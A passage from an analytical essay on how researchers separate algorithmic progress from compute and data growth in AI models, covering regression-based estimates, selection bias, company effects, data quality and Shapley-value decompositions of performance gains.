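This happens because the two terms of the loss are about the same size. For the smallest model and dataset in the sample, the preprint's fitted constants give a parameter term of about 2.5 and a data term of about 2.2. Over a year the loss then falls by about $2.5a + 2.2b$, where $a$ is the parameter trend and $b$ the data trend, so raising one and lowering the other by a similar amount hardly changes the prediction. Models with many parameters and little data, or the reverse, help only a little to separate the trends because the fitted exponents are so small. A model a thousand times larger has a parameter term only 1.6 times smaller.

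The split between the time trend and compute growth is unstable across the preprint's several versions of the equation. The table converts their published coefficients into yearly growth factors.

| Version | Effective parameters | Effective data | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.06× | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| With an irreducible loss | 1.12× | 2.2× | 2.5× |
| Allowing for correlated errors among models from one paper | 1.41× | 1.7× | 2.4× |
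| With a separate term for the transformer | 0.64× | 6.7× | 4.3× |

The first three versions give nearly the same estimate of effective compute, although their estimates of growth in effective parameters range from 6% to 41% a year. The version with a transformer term implies that each year laboratories became a third worse at using parameters and almost seven times better at using data. Its total trend is also faster, which is suspicious because taking out the transformer's contribution should have slowed it.

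Cross-validation doesn't settle the matter either. These are the lowest test errors in the preprint for five forms of the equation, all with separate constants for each test collection:

| Where technique improves | Test error |
|---|---|
| Parameters and data, with separate trends (preferred) | 0.0486 |
| Data only | 0.0487 |
| Both equally (Hicks-neutral) | 0.0490 |
| Parameters only | 0.0493 |
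| Nowhere | 0.0631 |

The errors of the four forms with a trend are within 0.0007 of each other. Adjusting the penalty on large coefficients changes the preferred version's error by more than that, from 0.0486 to 0.0505. The data therefore provide almost no evidence about where the trend belongs. Its placement matters for concerns about a shortage of training text, because techniques that get more from the same data would ease the shortage, but techniques that get more from the same number of parameters wouldn't.

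Peter Diamond, Daniel McFadden and Miguel Rodriguez studied this problem in economics in 1978. They considered a researcher who observes one economy's output, capital, labour, wages and return on capital at every date. The researcher wants to know how easily capital can replace labour (the elasticity of substitution) and whether technical change favours one of the two inputs (its bias). Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that almost any elasticity fits the observations if the bias can take whatever value is needed at each date. For instance, if wages rise relative to the return on capital, capital may have become more abundant while labour remained hard to replace, or technical change may have favoured labour. The data can't rule out either explanation because the researcher never sees the same technique used with two different mixes of inputs.

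A researcher can separate technical change from input growth either by assuming a shape for technical change, such as a constant yearly rate, or by comparing producers who use the same technique with different inputs. Ho and colleagues do both. They assume constant exponential trends, and their dataset includes many models from each year with different mixes of parameters and training data. But comparing these models is valid only if laboratories publishing at the same time use equally good technique.

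### When better algorithms change the size of the training run

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) disputes that condition, which taken literally would mean that Anthropic, xAI and a university department all had equally good algorithms in 2025. Whitfill replaces the shared trend with a trend plus a residual $\varepsilon$, which measures how far a laboratory's technique is ahead of or behind the average for its date. By construction, $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the date, but it may well correlate with the size of the training run, because laboratories test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute and data to use.

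To keep the algebra simple, Whitfill assumes a very large model and no irreducible loss, which leaves only the data term of the scaling law. With $D$ for dataset size, $\beta$ for its exponent and $b$ for the data trend, the true relationship is

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - b\,t - \beta\varepsilon$$

The regression includes every term except the last. If laboratories with better technique also use more data, then loss falls for two reasons when $D$ rises, and the regression attributes both to $D$. With many observations, the estimates approach

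$$\hat\beta = \beta(1+k), \qquad \hat b = b - \beta h k, \qquad k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ln D, \varepsilon)}{V}$$

Here $h$ is the yearly logarithmic growth of datasets, and $V$ is the variance that remains in $\ln D$ after removing its trend over time. The quantity of interest is $r = b/\beta$, the yearly growth of effective data through better technique. Whitfill's formula for the bias, rearranged, shows that the regression gives

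$$\hat r = \frac{r + h}{1 + k} - h$$

This is the formula from the start of the section, with data in place of compute. If the exponent is too high, the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low, and vice versa.

If better algorithms attract larger training runs, $k$ is positive and the regression understates progress. Whitfill thinks this is plausible because firms with the largest datasets also tend to have the best algorithms. But he also argues that a laboratory with better algorithms than its rivals can release the leading model without a huge dataset, so good technique might go with smaller runs. The regression would then overstate progress. He proves that the bias always has the opposite sign to the correlation between algorithm quality and run size, provided that $k$ stays above −1, and concludes that the sign of that correlation is hard to know.

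Whitfill checked the result with simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. He set the true rate of progress to 45% a year and the exponent to 0.37, then generated losses 1,000 times for each of several correlations between technique and dataset size. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated rate of progress was 16.5% a year, and with −0.5 it was 93%. He warns that these magnitudes depend on how much technique varies among laboratories, which he had to assume.

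Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the bias. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, and so avoid selection bias, give an exponent of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Dividing by an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. If that applied to the whole estimate, a doubling time of 8.4 months would become more than six years. He calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

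The ninefold figure also fits poorly with his own formulas. It corrects the exponent and leaves the time trend as it was, but selection would distort both. His simulation results imply that datasets in the sample grew at a logarithmic rate of about 0.95 a year. Ho and colleagues' preprint coefficients give a measured $\hat r$ of 0.9. If selection explained the whole drop from 0.37 to 0.04, then $1 + k$ would be 0.108, and the true rate would be

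$$r = 0.108 \times (0.9 + 0.95) - 0.95 \approx -0.75$$

Techniques would have become half as efficient every year, which is absurd. So in this simplified model, selection can't explain most of the gap between the exponents. The omission of irreducible loss and the narrow range of compute in the sample are more likely explanations. The objection is still valid, because in the simulations a moderate correlation is enough to change the estimate by a factor of two or three.

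Anson Ho accepts the criticism in an Epoch AI essay, calling the assumption of equal software quality across laboratories clearly false and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks algorithmic progress is several-fold a year, partly because different methods give similar answers. He also points out that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model from 2025, did much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the same training compute, and he converts this difference into a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The comparison is useful evidence because it holds both the company and the training compute fixed. However, converting scores into a compute factor requires an estimate of how scores rise with compute, and Ho takes this from other GPT models that differ in age as well as size.

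Whitfill's criticism applies to almost any estimate based on published models, including those that use a fixed performance threshold. He recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms, or data in which a laboratory's compute changed for reasons unrelated to algorithm quality.

### Adding the company to the regression

If laboratories differ in technique, a regression can include a separate term for each one. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of their scores come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The main benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For a model with score $y$ and training compute $C$, their equation is

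$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{company}} + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. A step, $\delta$, for each of three periods replaces a steady yearly trend. The company term $\nu$ covers ten major developers individually and groups the rest by size. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is specific to the model.

Tenfold more compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, and the last period is 0.69 above the first, so the progress that all companies shared is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{0.69/0.79}$, or about 7.5. The intermediate period is 0.70 above the first, so all of this progress came between the first and second periods. A constant trend would have hidden this pattern, which is strange for a field that was supposedly improving steadily.

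Company effects account for 14% to 18% of the differences in scores, and for up to 34% in samples of major developers' models split by training compute. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. But Mertens and colleagues also find large differences within companies. After allowing for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th percentile. This variation limits how well the design answers Whitfill's objection. A company term removes a company's lasting advantage, but companies choose compute separately for each model, and may give a promising method a larger run than a mediocre one.

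The estimate of shared progress also depends heavily on which models are in the sample. The factors below come from the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for four samples.

| Sample | Models | Effect of tenfold compute (log-odds) | Shared progress, first to last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, less compute | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
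| Major developers, more compute | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

In samples where compute seems to matter less, shared progress seems larger, as in the made-up example at the start of the section. The period effect isn't statistically significant among all major developers or among their smaller models. Replacing the three periods with quarters or a smooth trend barely changes the division of score differences, but the choice of sample changes the estimated rate of progress thirtyfold.

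Mertens and colleagues' most quoted result is that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. They add up the fitted terms for the best model of a period and calculate the share that comes from compute. It is 77% for Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 model, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The change between these two models is easier to interpret. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds:

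- More compute contributed +2.9.
- Shared progress contributed +0.7.
- The difference between the two companies contributed +0.3.
- The model-specific remainder contributed −1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored well below what its compute, company and date would predict.

The decomposition attributes more than the entire gain to compute, and a large negative remainder cancels the excess. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the figure of $10^{27.6}$ FLOP is an outside estimate. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would contribute 2.1 and the remainder would be −0.5. Because of this uncertainty, Mertens and colleagues repeat the analysis without such estimates. The best model is then DeepSeek V3, for which compute contributes 1.5 and shared progress 0.7, a ratio of about two to one instead of four to one.

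Among major developers, the compute needed by the smallest model scoring at least 15% fell 50-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold from shared progress. Roughly half of the gain, in log-odds, came from company effects, since the first model to reach 15% was Google's and the smallest was Nvidia's. Measuring compute at a fixed threshold means using the most efficient model available, so part of the measured trend is the difference between an average company and an unusually good one.

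### Comparing a time slope with a compute slope

Whitfill suggests random assignment as a remedy. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, used it for a different choice, randomly assigning over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without one. He then measured how long they took to complete tasks that averaged about 26 minutes.

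Merali estimated the split between compute and algorithms in three steps:

1. He regressed the logarithm of task time on the model's release month. Each month reduced it by 0.0069, or about 0.083 a year.
2. He regressed it on the logarithm of training compute. Tenfold more compute reduced it by 0.061. Training compute grew about 6-fold a year, which is 0.79 of a factor of ten in logarithms, so compute accounts for about 0.048 a year.
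3. He subtracted the compute effect from the total and called the remaining 0.035 algorithmic progress.

The abstract gives the shares as 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, while the discussion gives 58% and 42%. The figures above produce the discussion's shares. The abstract's shares come from a regression without controls for the workers' characteristics, which has a slightly steeper time slope of 0.0071 a month.

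Neither pair of shares is estimated precisely enough to mean much. The compute slope has a p-value of about 0.31, so it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Its standard error of 0.059 implies a 95% interval for compute's share from roughly −50% to 170%. Merali mentions the imprecision, but the abstract gives the split without that caveat.

The two slopes also come from different samples. The time regression has 470 observations and includes workers without AI, whom Merali places at month zero, November 2022, so part of the time slope may be the benefit of having any AI at all. The compute regression covers only the 316 observations from workers who had a model. Even with identical samples, subtracting one slope from the other wouldn't isolate the contribution of algorithms. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better technique, so a regression on compute alone picks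 up some of the effect of technique, and the remainder is too small. Merali describes a regression with both variables, which would address this, but his tables report only separate ones. With 13 models, the joint regression would probably have been too imprecise to help. Random assignment makes the workers using each model comparable, but developers still chose how much compute to train each model with.

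### Better data and easier tests

Even if a regression perfectly separated compute from time, it would not show what the time trend consists of. The trend includes every improvement over time that the dataset does not record as a separate variable, and the largest of these is probably better training data.

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that the name "algorithmic progress" is misleading because labs' training data changed from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, while their network designs changed much less. Beren also sees signs that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, including Muon, a new method for adjusting parameters during training, and new attention designs from DeepSeek.

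An experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured the contributions of data and model recipes separately. The experimenters took one public recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained combinations with budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, choosing the best balance of parameters and data for each, and tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and the newer recipes a gain of 3.7, so data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain in logarithms. Because the experimenters set the compute themselves, the kind of selection Whitfill describes can't affect the result.

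The experimenters say that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. The compute figures suggest more overlap. Independent gains would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. A better recipe seems to help less when the text is already good, or better text seems to help less when the recipe is already good.

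A joint gain of 1.57-fold a year is also well below the roughly 3-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated. The experimenters give several reasons: some recipes help only at larger scales, every run used the same old tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces), and the recipes and text collections may not be the best of their years. The share due to data could also differ in frontier models. The experimenters suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text, and they didn't test synthetic data.

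Models trained on other models' outputs cause a further problem for the regressions. DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the outputs of the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capability with 3% of its training compute. In a table of models, this would look like a thirtyfold algorithmic gain, although DistilBERT couldn't have existed without the compute spent on BERT. Ho and colleagues exclude models trained this way. Mertens and colleagues count good "teacher" models as one possible source of company efficiency, and their 60-fold figure for Microsoft may partly reflect its Phi models, which learned largely from synthetic text.

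The time trend also includes gains from training aimed at a particular benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis with MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, their estimate of shared progress rose from 7.5-fold to 11-fold, and the gap between efficient and inefficient models within a company rose from 41-fold to 186-fold. They suggest that some developers targeted mathematics. Any single rate of progress for language models therefore depends on the test chosen and how hard companies were working on it at the time.

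For language-model loss, a gradual change in how researchers split text into tokens would similarly look like progress. Ho and colleagues tested for this by adding a term for vocabulary size, the number of distinct tokens a model can predict. The estimated doubling time was then 8.0 months, close to the original 8.4, and the regression's predictions were equally good. The test is weak, though, because most models evaluated on the same text collection had similar vocabulary sizes, which left little variation for estimating the term's effect.

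If every model had switched from whole words to pieces of words between 2012 and 2023, with the 30% drop in perplexity mentioned earlier, the switch alone would have lowered perplexity by about 3% a year, compared with the 10% a year from better algorithms. That is a rough upper limit, and the actual effect is probably much smaller because the vocabularies were so similar.

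## Dividing a performance gain among its causes with Shapley values

A doubling time measures how fast technique improved, but not how much technique, compute and data each contributed to the gain between two particular models. The fitted coefficients would give that split directly if the effects simply added up. In the fitted equations, though, the effect of each input depends on the levels of the others, so no input has a single contribution.

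Suppose a hypothetical image classifier appears eight years after AlexNet, with 1,000 times the compute and 100 times the images. Putting the changes into Erdil and Besiroglu's image equation one at a time and in combination gives these predictions:

| What changes from AlexNet | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% |
| Algorithms (eight years later) | 78.4% |
| Compute | 75.0% |
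| Data | 62.9% |
| Algorithms and compute | 84.0% |
| Algorithms and data | 80.9% |
| Compute and data | 77.8% |
| All three | 86.8% |

The whole gain is 26.1 points. There are six orders in which to make the three changes, and each order divides the gain differently. (Some rows add up to 26.2 because of rounding.)

| Order of changes | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, compute, data | 17.7 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
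| Algorithms, data, compute | 17.7 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Compute, algorithms, data | 9.1 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Compute, data, algorithms | 9.0 | 14.3 | 2.8 |
| Data, algorithms, compute | 18.0 | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Data, compute, algorithms | 9.0 | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Average | 13.4 | 10.1 | 2.6 |

Eight years of algorithmic progress add about 18 points if counted before the extra compute, but only 9 if counted after it. The compute part of the equation flattens as it approaches 1, so whichever of the two is counted later adds less. Depending on the order, algorithms account for 34% to 69% of the gain. Because none of the six orders is wrong, Erdil and Besiroglu average over all of them, which gives 51% for algorithms, 39% for compute and 10% for data in this example.

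### The Shapley value

The average over all orders is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which groups of players can earn more together than separately and have to divide the proceeds. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players and $v(S)$ the amount that a group $S$ can earn without the others. Player $i$ then receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

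The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining group $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

To apply this to AI models, the players are the changes between the earlier model and the later one, and $v(S)$ is the predicted gain when only the changes in $S$ happen. With three players the weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the algorithm part of the example is

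$$\tfrac13(78.4-60.7) + \tfrac16(84.0-75.0) + \tfrac16(80.9-62.9) + \tfrac13(86.8-77.8) \approx 13.4$$

Starting from the later model and undoing the changes one at a time gives the same answer. Each extra factor doubles the number of predictions needed. This is not a problem with a fitted equation, but it would take a lot of compute if each prediction required training a network.

Shapley did not start from the average. He started from conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only this formula meets them. Sobolev, in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives three:

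- Efficiency: the players who affect the outcome divide the whole amount among themselves, and a player who never changes anything gets nothing.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players doesn't change what each one gets, so two players who always add the same amount receive the same share.
- Linearity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Economists met the same problem when they tried to explain inequality by several causes. In *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, first circulated in 1999, Shorrocks (2013) proposed treating each cause as a player. According to Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, economists have since used the method on wealth, earnings and the explanatory power of regressions. Audoly and colleagues list four Shapley conditions because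 they treat the rule about players who change nothing as a separate condition.

Efficiency makes the shares add up to 100%. Linearity is convenient because, if a capability index is the average of ten benchmarks, for example, each factor's contribution to the index is the average of its contributions to the ten. Symmetry is the questionable condition here, because it ignores the order in which the factors actually improved. Even if better technique came first and large compute budgets came later, the Shapley value gives as much weight to orders in which compute comes first as to orders in which technique does.

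### Two factors

With only algorithms and compute, the formula is short enough to show what drives the answer. Let $a$ be the logarithm of the compute-equivalent gain from better algorithms and $c$ the logarithm of the growth in physical compute. Effective compute then grows by $a + c$ in logarithms, and performance is $h(a+c)$ for some increasing function $h$. If algorithms come first they add $h(a) - h(0)$, and if they come second they add $h(a+c) - h(c)$. Averaging the two and dividing by the total gain gives

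$$\text{algorithm share} = \frac12 + \frac{h(a) - h(c)}{2\,[h(a+c) - h(0)]}$$

The algorithm's share is above one half exactly when the new algorithm with the old compute beats the old algorithm with the new compute. A 2020 study that Ho and colleagues describe ran this comparison on programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Programs from 2019 running on 1999 hardware solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Treating the two results as equal gives $h(a) = h(c)$, so the algorithm's share is one half whatever the shape of $h$.

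If $h$ is a straight line, the formula reduces to

$$\frac12 + \frac{a - c}{2(a+c)} = \frac{a}{a+c}$$

which is the log share, and the order no longer matters. For example, between about 2001 and 2020 computer hardware made linear programming (a kind of optimisation problem) 20 times faster and better algorithms made it 9 times faster, for a total of 180 times. On a logarithmic scale the speed-ups simply add, and the algorithm share is $\ln 9 / \ln 180$, or 42%.

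If $h$ flattens so much that either factor alone could nearly reach the ceiling, $h(a)$ and $h(c)$ are almost equal and the Shapley share approaches one half. The strength of this effect depends on the scaling exponent $\gamma$. Reducible loss falls as effective compute to the power $-\gamma$, and $h$ is the fraction of that loss removed. In the next table, algorithms contribute a 10-fold gain and compute grows 1,000-fold, so the log share of algorithms is 25%.

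| Exponent $\gamma$ | Algorithm share |
|---|---|
| 0.025 | 25.0% |
| 0.154 | 26.5% |
| 0.5 | 35.6% |
| 1 | 45.0% |

The first two exponents come from the language and image regressions. At these values, the Shapley share of a fall in loss is almost the same as the log share, so the averaging hardly matters. It matters more for scores with a hard ceiling, such as benchmark accuracy.

### Results for image classification

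Erdil and Besiroglu applied the method to eleven pairs from six classifiers. ResNet50 and ResNeXt-101, both from the mid-2010s, were trained on ImageNet alone, as was AlexNet. BiT-L and the two vision transformers (VIT-H/14 and VIT-e) also used far larger image collections. The "through data" column shows how much of the algorithm share comes from better use of images rather than better use of compute.

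| Models compared | Algorithms | of which through data | Compute | Data | Algorithms, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet50 | 64.9% | 5.2% | 35.1% | none | 65.0% |
| AlexNet → ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 5.9% | 29.3% | none | 70.6% |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 40.8% | 4.9% | 47.2% | 12.1% | 39.9% |
| AlexNet → VIT-H/14 | 43.7% | 5.4% | 44.4% | 11.9% | 43.0% |
| AlexNet → VIT-e | 41.6% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% | 40.2% |
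| ResNet50 → BiT-L | 30.7% | 5.1% | 47.3% | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| ResNet50 → VIT-H/14 | 35.2% | 6.0% | 43.4% | 21.4% | 34.4% |
| ResNet50 → VIT-e | 34.1% | 6.4% | 40.9% | 25.0% | 32.7% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 24.9% | 4.4% | 49.8% | 25.4% | 24.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 → VIT-H/14 | 30.1% | 5.5% | 45.3% | 24.5% | 29.3% |
| ResNeXt-101 → VIT-e | 30.3% | 6.1% | 41.6% | 28.1% | 28.9% |

Erdil and Besiroglu summarise the shares as 25% to 70% for algorithms and 30% to 55% for compute, although the largest compute share in their table is 49.8%. They conclude that algorithms have been roughly as important as compute. The averages over the eleven pairs, 41% for algorithms and 43% for compute, support that. But algorithms had a larger share than compute in only two pairs, the two in which the dataset didn't grow. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more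 in the later ones.

Better use of compute accounts for 4 to 11 times as much of the gain as better use of data. This ratio is uncertain because the data trend behind it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

(The published table has an error in its column for the size of each gain. It lists 23.7 points for AlexNet to ResNet50, but AlexNet to BiT-L is 24.2 and ResNet50 to BiT-L is 10.4, which leaves 13.8. The other pairs also imply 13.8, and AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 should be 17.6 instead of 24.0. The shares look unaffected. With a gain of 13.8 points and a gap of four years, the fitted equation gives algorithms about 70%, close to the published 64.9%, whereas a gain of 23.7 points would give them about 28%.)

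### Results for language models

Ho and colleagues split the fall in predicted perplexity among four causes: more parameters, more data, better use of parameters and better use of data. The algorithm column below is the sum of the last two.

| Models compared | More parameters | More data | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) → LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| RNN → Transformer (2018) | 40.8% | 26.3% | 32.9% |
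| RNN → GPT-2 (2019) | 42.9% | 32.5% | 24.6% |
| RNN → GPT-3 | 48.6% | 32.4% | 18.9% |
| RNN → Gopher (2021) | 48.4% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| LSTM → Transformer | 79.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| LSTM → GPT-2 | 65.8% | 21.2% | 13.0% |
| LSTM → GPT-3 | 64.1% | 25.2% | 10.7% |
| LSTM → Gopher | 63.2% | 22.3% | 14.5% |
| Transformer → GPT-2 | 48.7% | 46.3% | 4.9% |
| Transformer → GPT-3 | 56.8% | 35.9% | 7.2% |
| Transformer → Gopher | 56.1% | 31.1% | 12.8% |

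The RNN (recurrent neural network) and the LSTM (long short-term memory network) are older designs that read text one token at a time. The Transformer here is a 2018 language model by Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli, the earliest of its kind in the dataset. Ho and colleagues conclude that algorithms contributed 5% to 40% of the gains and scaling 60% to 95%.

They also give a cruder estimate without Shapley values. From 2014 to 2023, their doubling time implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from algorithms, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. The log share of algorithms is then 42%, higher than any in the table. They say the Shapley results weakly support this picture, since scaling contributes more than algorithms in both, but 42% is more than twice the 19% share for RNN to GPT-3.

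The exponents are too small for curvature to explain the gap. One likely reason for it is that the chosen models grew much faster than the average budget. More data and better use of data act on the same term of the loss, so their shares, 32.4% and 16.8%, imply that the dataset grew roughly 5.7-fold a year. The same calculation gives about 4-fold a year for parameters. Parameters times data therefore grew roughly 20-fold a year from the RNN to GPT-3, whereas Ho and colleagues use 4-fold a year for compute budgets. Some of this is an artefact, because dataset size leaves out the repeated passes that many early models made.

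The fitted trend is almost entirely in the use of data. Near the smallest model in the sample, doubling effective data lowers the loss only about half as much as doubling parameters does, so the same effective compute lowers the loss less when it comes from technique than when it comes from a larger model.

### The "algorithm" factor is the calendar date

Both equations include a model's publication date but not its design. The algorithm share is the gain an equation predicts from moving the date forward while the inputs stay the same. The algorithm share between two models published on the same day would therefore be zero, even if one used a far better design.

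The 20.8% in the row from LSTM to Transformer is therefore the effect of two years of average progress, not a measurement of what the new design contributed. A worse design published in 2018 with the same number of parameters and the same data would have received the same credit.

Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's effect separately by multiplying the predicted loss of every transformer by an extra constant. Their data had 103 transformers and 127 other models. The constant lowers the loss by 4.6% (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%). They convert this into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7) for a training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. At the average rate, that is nearly two years of progress, or about a fifth of the algorithmic gains in nine years.

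The LSTM and the Transformer in the table are also two years apart, so the credit from the date happens to match the Transformer's own effect, but the two effects add together. In the equation with the extra constant, the yearly trend still lowers the loss by about 2% a year, on top of the 4.6%. That more than doubles the algorithmic part of the gain from LSTM to Transformer, and would raise its share from a fifth to more than a third if the part from scaling stayed the same. Ho and colleagues warn that their method can't measure individual innovations, and that experiments are better suited to that.

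The dates also explain much of the pattern in the table. The Transformer and GPT-2 are less than a year apart, so the trend adds little between them, and the algorithm share is 4.9%. Measured from the Transformer, Gopher's algorithm share is nearly twice GPT-3's, although the two models are similar in scale. GPT-3 came out in 2020 (the paper's table labels it 2021) and Gopher at the end of 2021, and the extra time alone would produce a difference of about this size.

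The falling algorithm share can't be evidence that algorithmic progress slowed down. Both equations assume a constant trend, so the share can fall only when inputs grow faster or when the two models are closer together in time. Ho and colleagues favour faster compute growth as the explanation. They reject a decline in innovation because progress looked slightly faster after 2018 in their under-powered test of cutoff years.

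### Which pair to compare

The choice of which pair of models to compare matters more than any other choice in these studies. Depending on the pair, the share of the gain credited to algorithms ranges from 25% to 71% for images and from 5% to 41% for text. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the mixture of causes differed between periods, but the method also gives inconsistent answers for the same period.

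The published algorithm share of the gain from AlexNet to BiT-L is 41%. Splitting the comparison at ResNet50 raises the share to 50%, with algorithms accounting for 64.9% of the first 13.8 points and 30.7% of the remaining 10.4. Splitting at ResNeXt-101 gives 58%. The direct comparison gives a lower share because it gives weight to orders in which compute and data came first, while the intermediate models reflect the actual order, in which technique improved early and the large budgets came later. Shorter steps follow the history more closely, so 50% or 58% seems the better description of those years.

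Averaging the shares over many pairs of models avoids relying on a single pair, but it doesn't fix the problem. The eleven image comparisons reuse the same six models, and six of the comparisons start from ResNet50 or ResNeXt-101, which already had most of the early gains in technique.

### Whether data counts as scaling, and how to group factors

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithms and compute contribute about equally, but they treat data as a separate cause. If data counts as scaling, the average split is 41% algorithms and 59% scaling, and the split for ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L is 25% and 75%. Ho and colleagues do count data as scaling, because training a model on more text in a single pass also uses more compute. The two papers therefore compare different things when they compare algorithms with compute.

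Grouping can also change the shares, because the Shapley value treats every factor on the list as one player. In the hypothetical example from the start of the section, treating compute and data as a single factor changes the algorithm share from 51.3% to 51.1%. Splitting the date into its compute and data trends gives 51.2%. The effect of grouping is small when the factors interact weakly but large when they interact strongly. If a gain requires all of $n$ factors, each gets a share of $1/n$, so a researcher can shrink the algorithm share by listing more kinds of scaling. The "Owen" in Audoly and colleagues' title refers to Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the value to groups of players that move together.

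### Which scale to measure the gain on

Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their decomposition with log-odds in place of accuracy. No algorithm share moved by more than 1.4 points. (Two rows of the published log-odds table add up to 98.6% and 103.1%, which is impossible for Shapley shares beyond rounding. They look like copying errors, because the data share from the second row would bring the first to exactly 100%.)

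They take this as a sign that the result is robust, but it is a weak test. In the two-factor formula, the scale affects the share only through the difference between $h(a)$ and $h(c)$. When algorithms and compute contribute similar amounts, that difference is small on any smooth scale. When the two models are close in performance, any smooth scale is nearly a straight line between them. Using perplexity, as Ho and colleagues do, also changes the share fairly little. For example, if loss falls from 5 to 3 and algorithms cause a quarter of the fall, their share of the fall in perplexity is 28%.

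A pass-or-fail threshold is a much harsher scale. Suppose that in the hypothetical example, all that matters is whether the classifier reaches a certain accuracy, as when a developer needs a system good enough for some use.

| Measure of performance | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Log-odds of accuracy | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Reaching 70% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
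| Reaching 80% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| Reaching 85% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If credit is given only for reaching 70%, algorithms and compute share it equally and data gets none, because either algorithms or compute is enough. If the threshold is 85%, data gets as much credit as each of the other two, because all three are needed, although data is worth 2.6 of the 26 points. Benchmarks on which early models score zero and later ones score well behave partly like this. Unlike a compute-equivalent gain, a Shapley decomposition doesn't need a performance threshold, but on such benchmarks the choice of scale creates the same problem.

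### Uncertainty in the shares

Neither paper gives intervals for its shares, although every share is uncertain because the fitted coefficients are. In the hypothetical example, the algorithm share is 51% at the central estimate, but 21% and 57% at the two ends of the published interval for the compute time trend, with the other coefficients held fixed. This is a rough check because the coefficients would change together in a real refit. Still, a decimal place in these tables means very little, and a difference of ten percentage points between two pairs could easily come from uncertainty in the fit.

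## Dividing algorithmic progress among individual innovations

A time trend measures algorithmic progress as a whole, but not how much of it came from the Transformer or from a better activation function. To credit individual innovations, researchers usually run ablations, in which they remove or revert one component of a training recipe and measure the change in performance. The size of that change depends on the other components in the recipe.

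### Three ways to give credit

Suppose an old recipe needs 120 units of compute to reach a certain loss. Adding innovation A cuts this to 30, adding innovation B cuts it to 40, and adding both cuts it to 20. The compute-equivalent gains are 4×, 3× and 6×. The innovations overlap, because their separate gains multiply to 12× but the joint gain is 6×.

A researcher could divide the credit in three ways:

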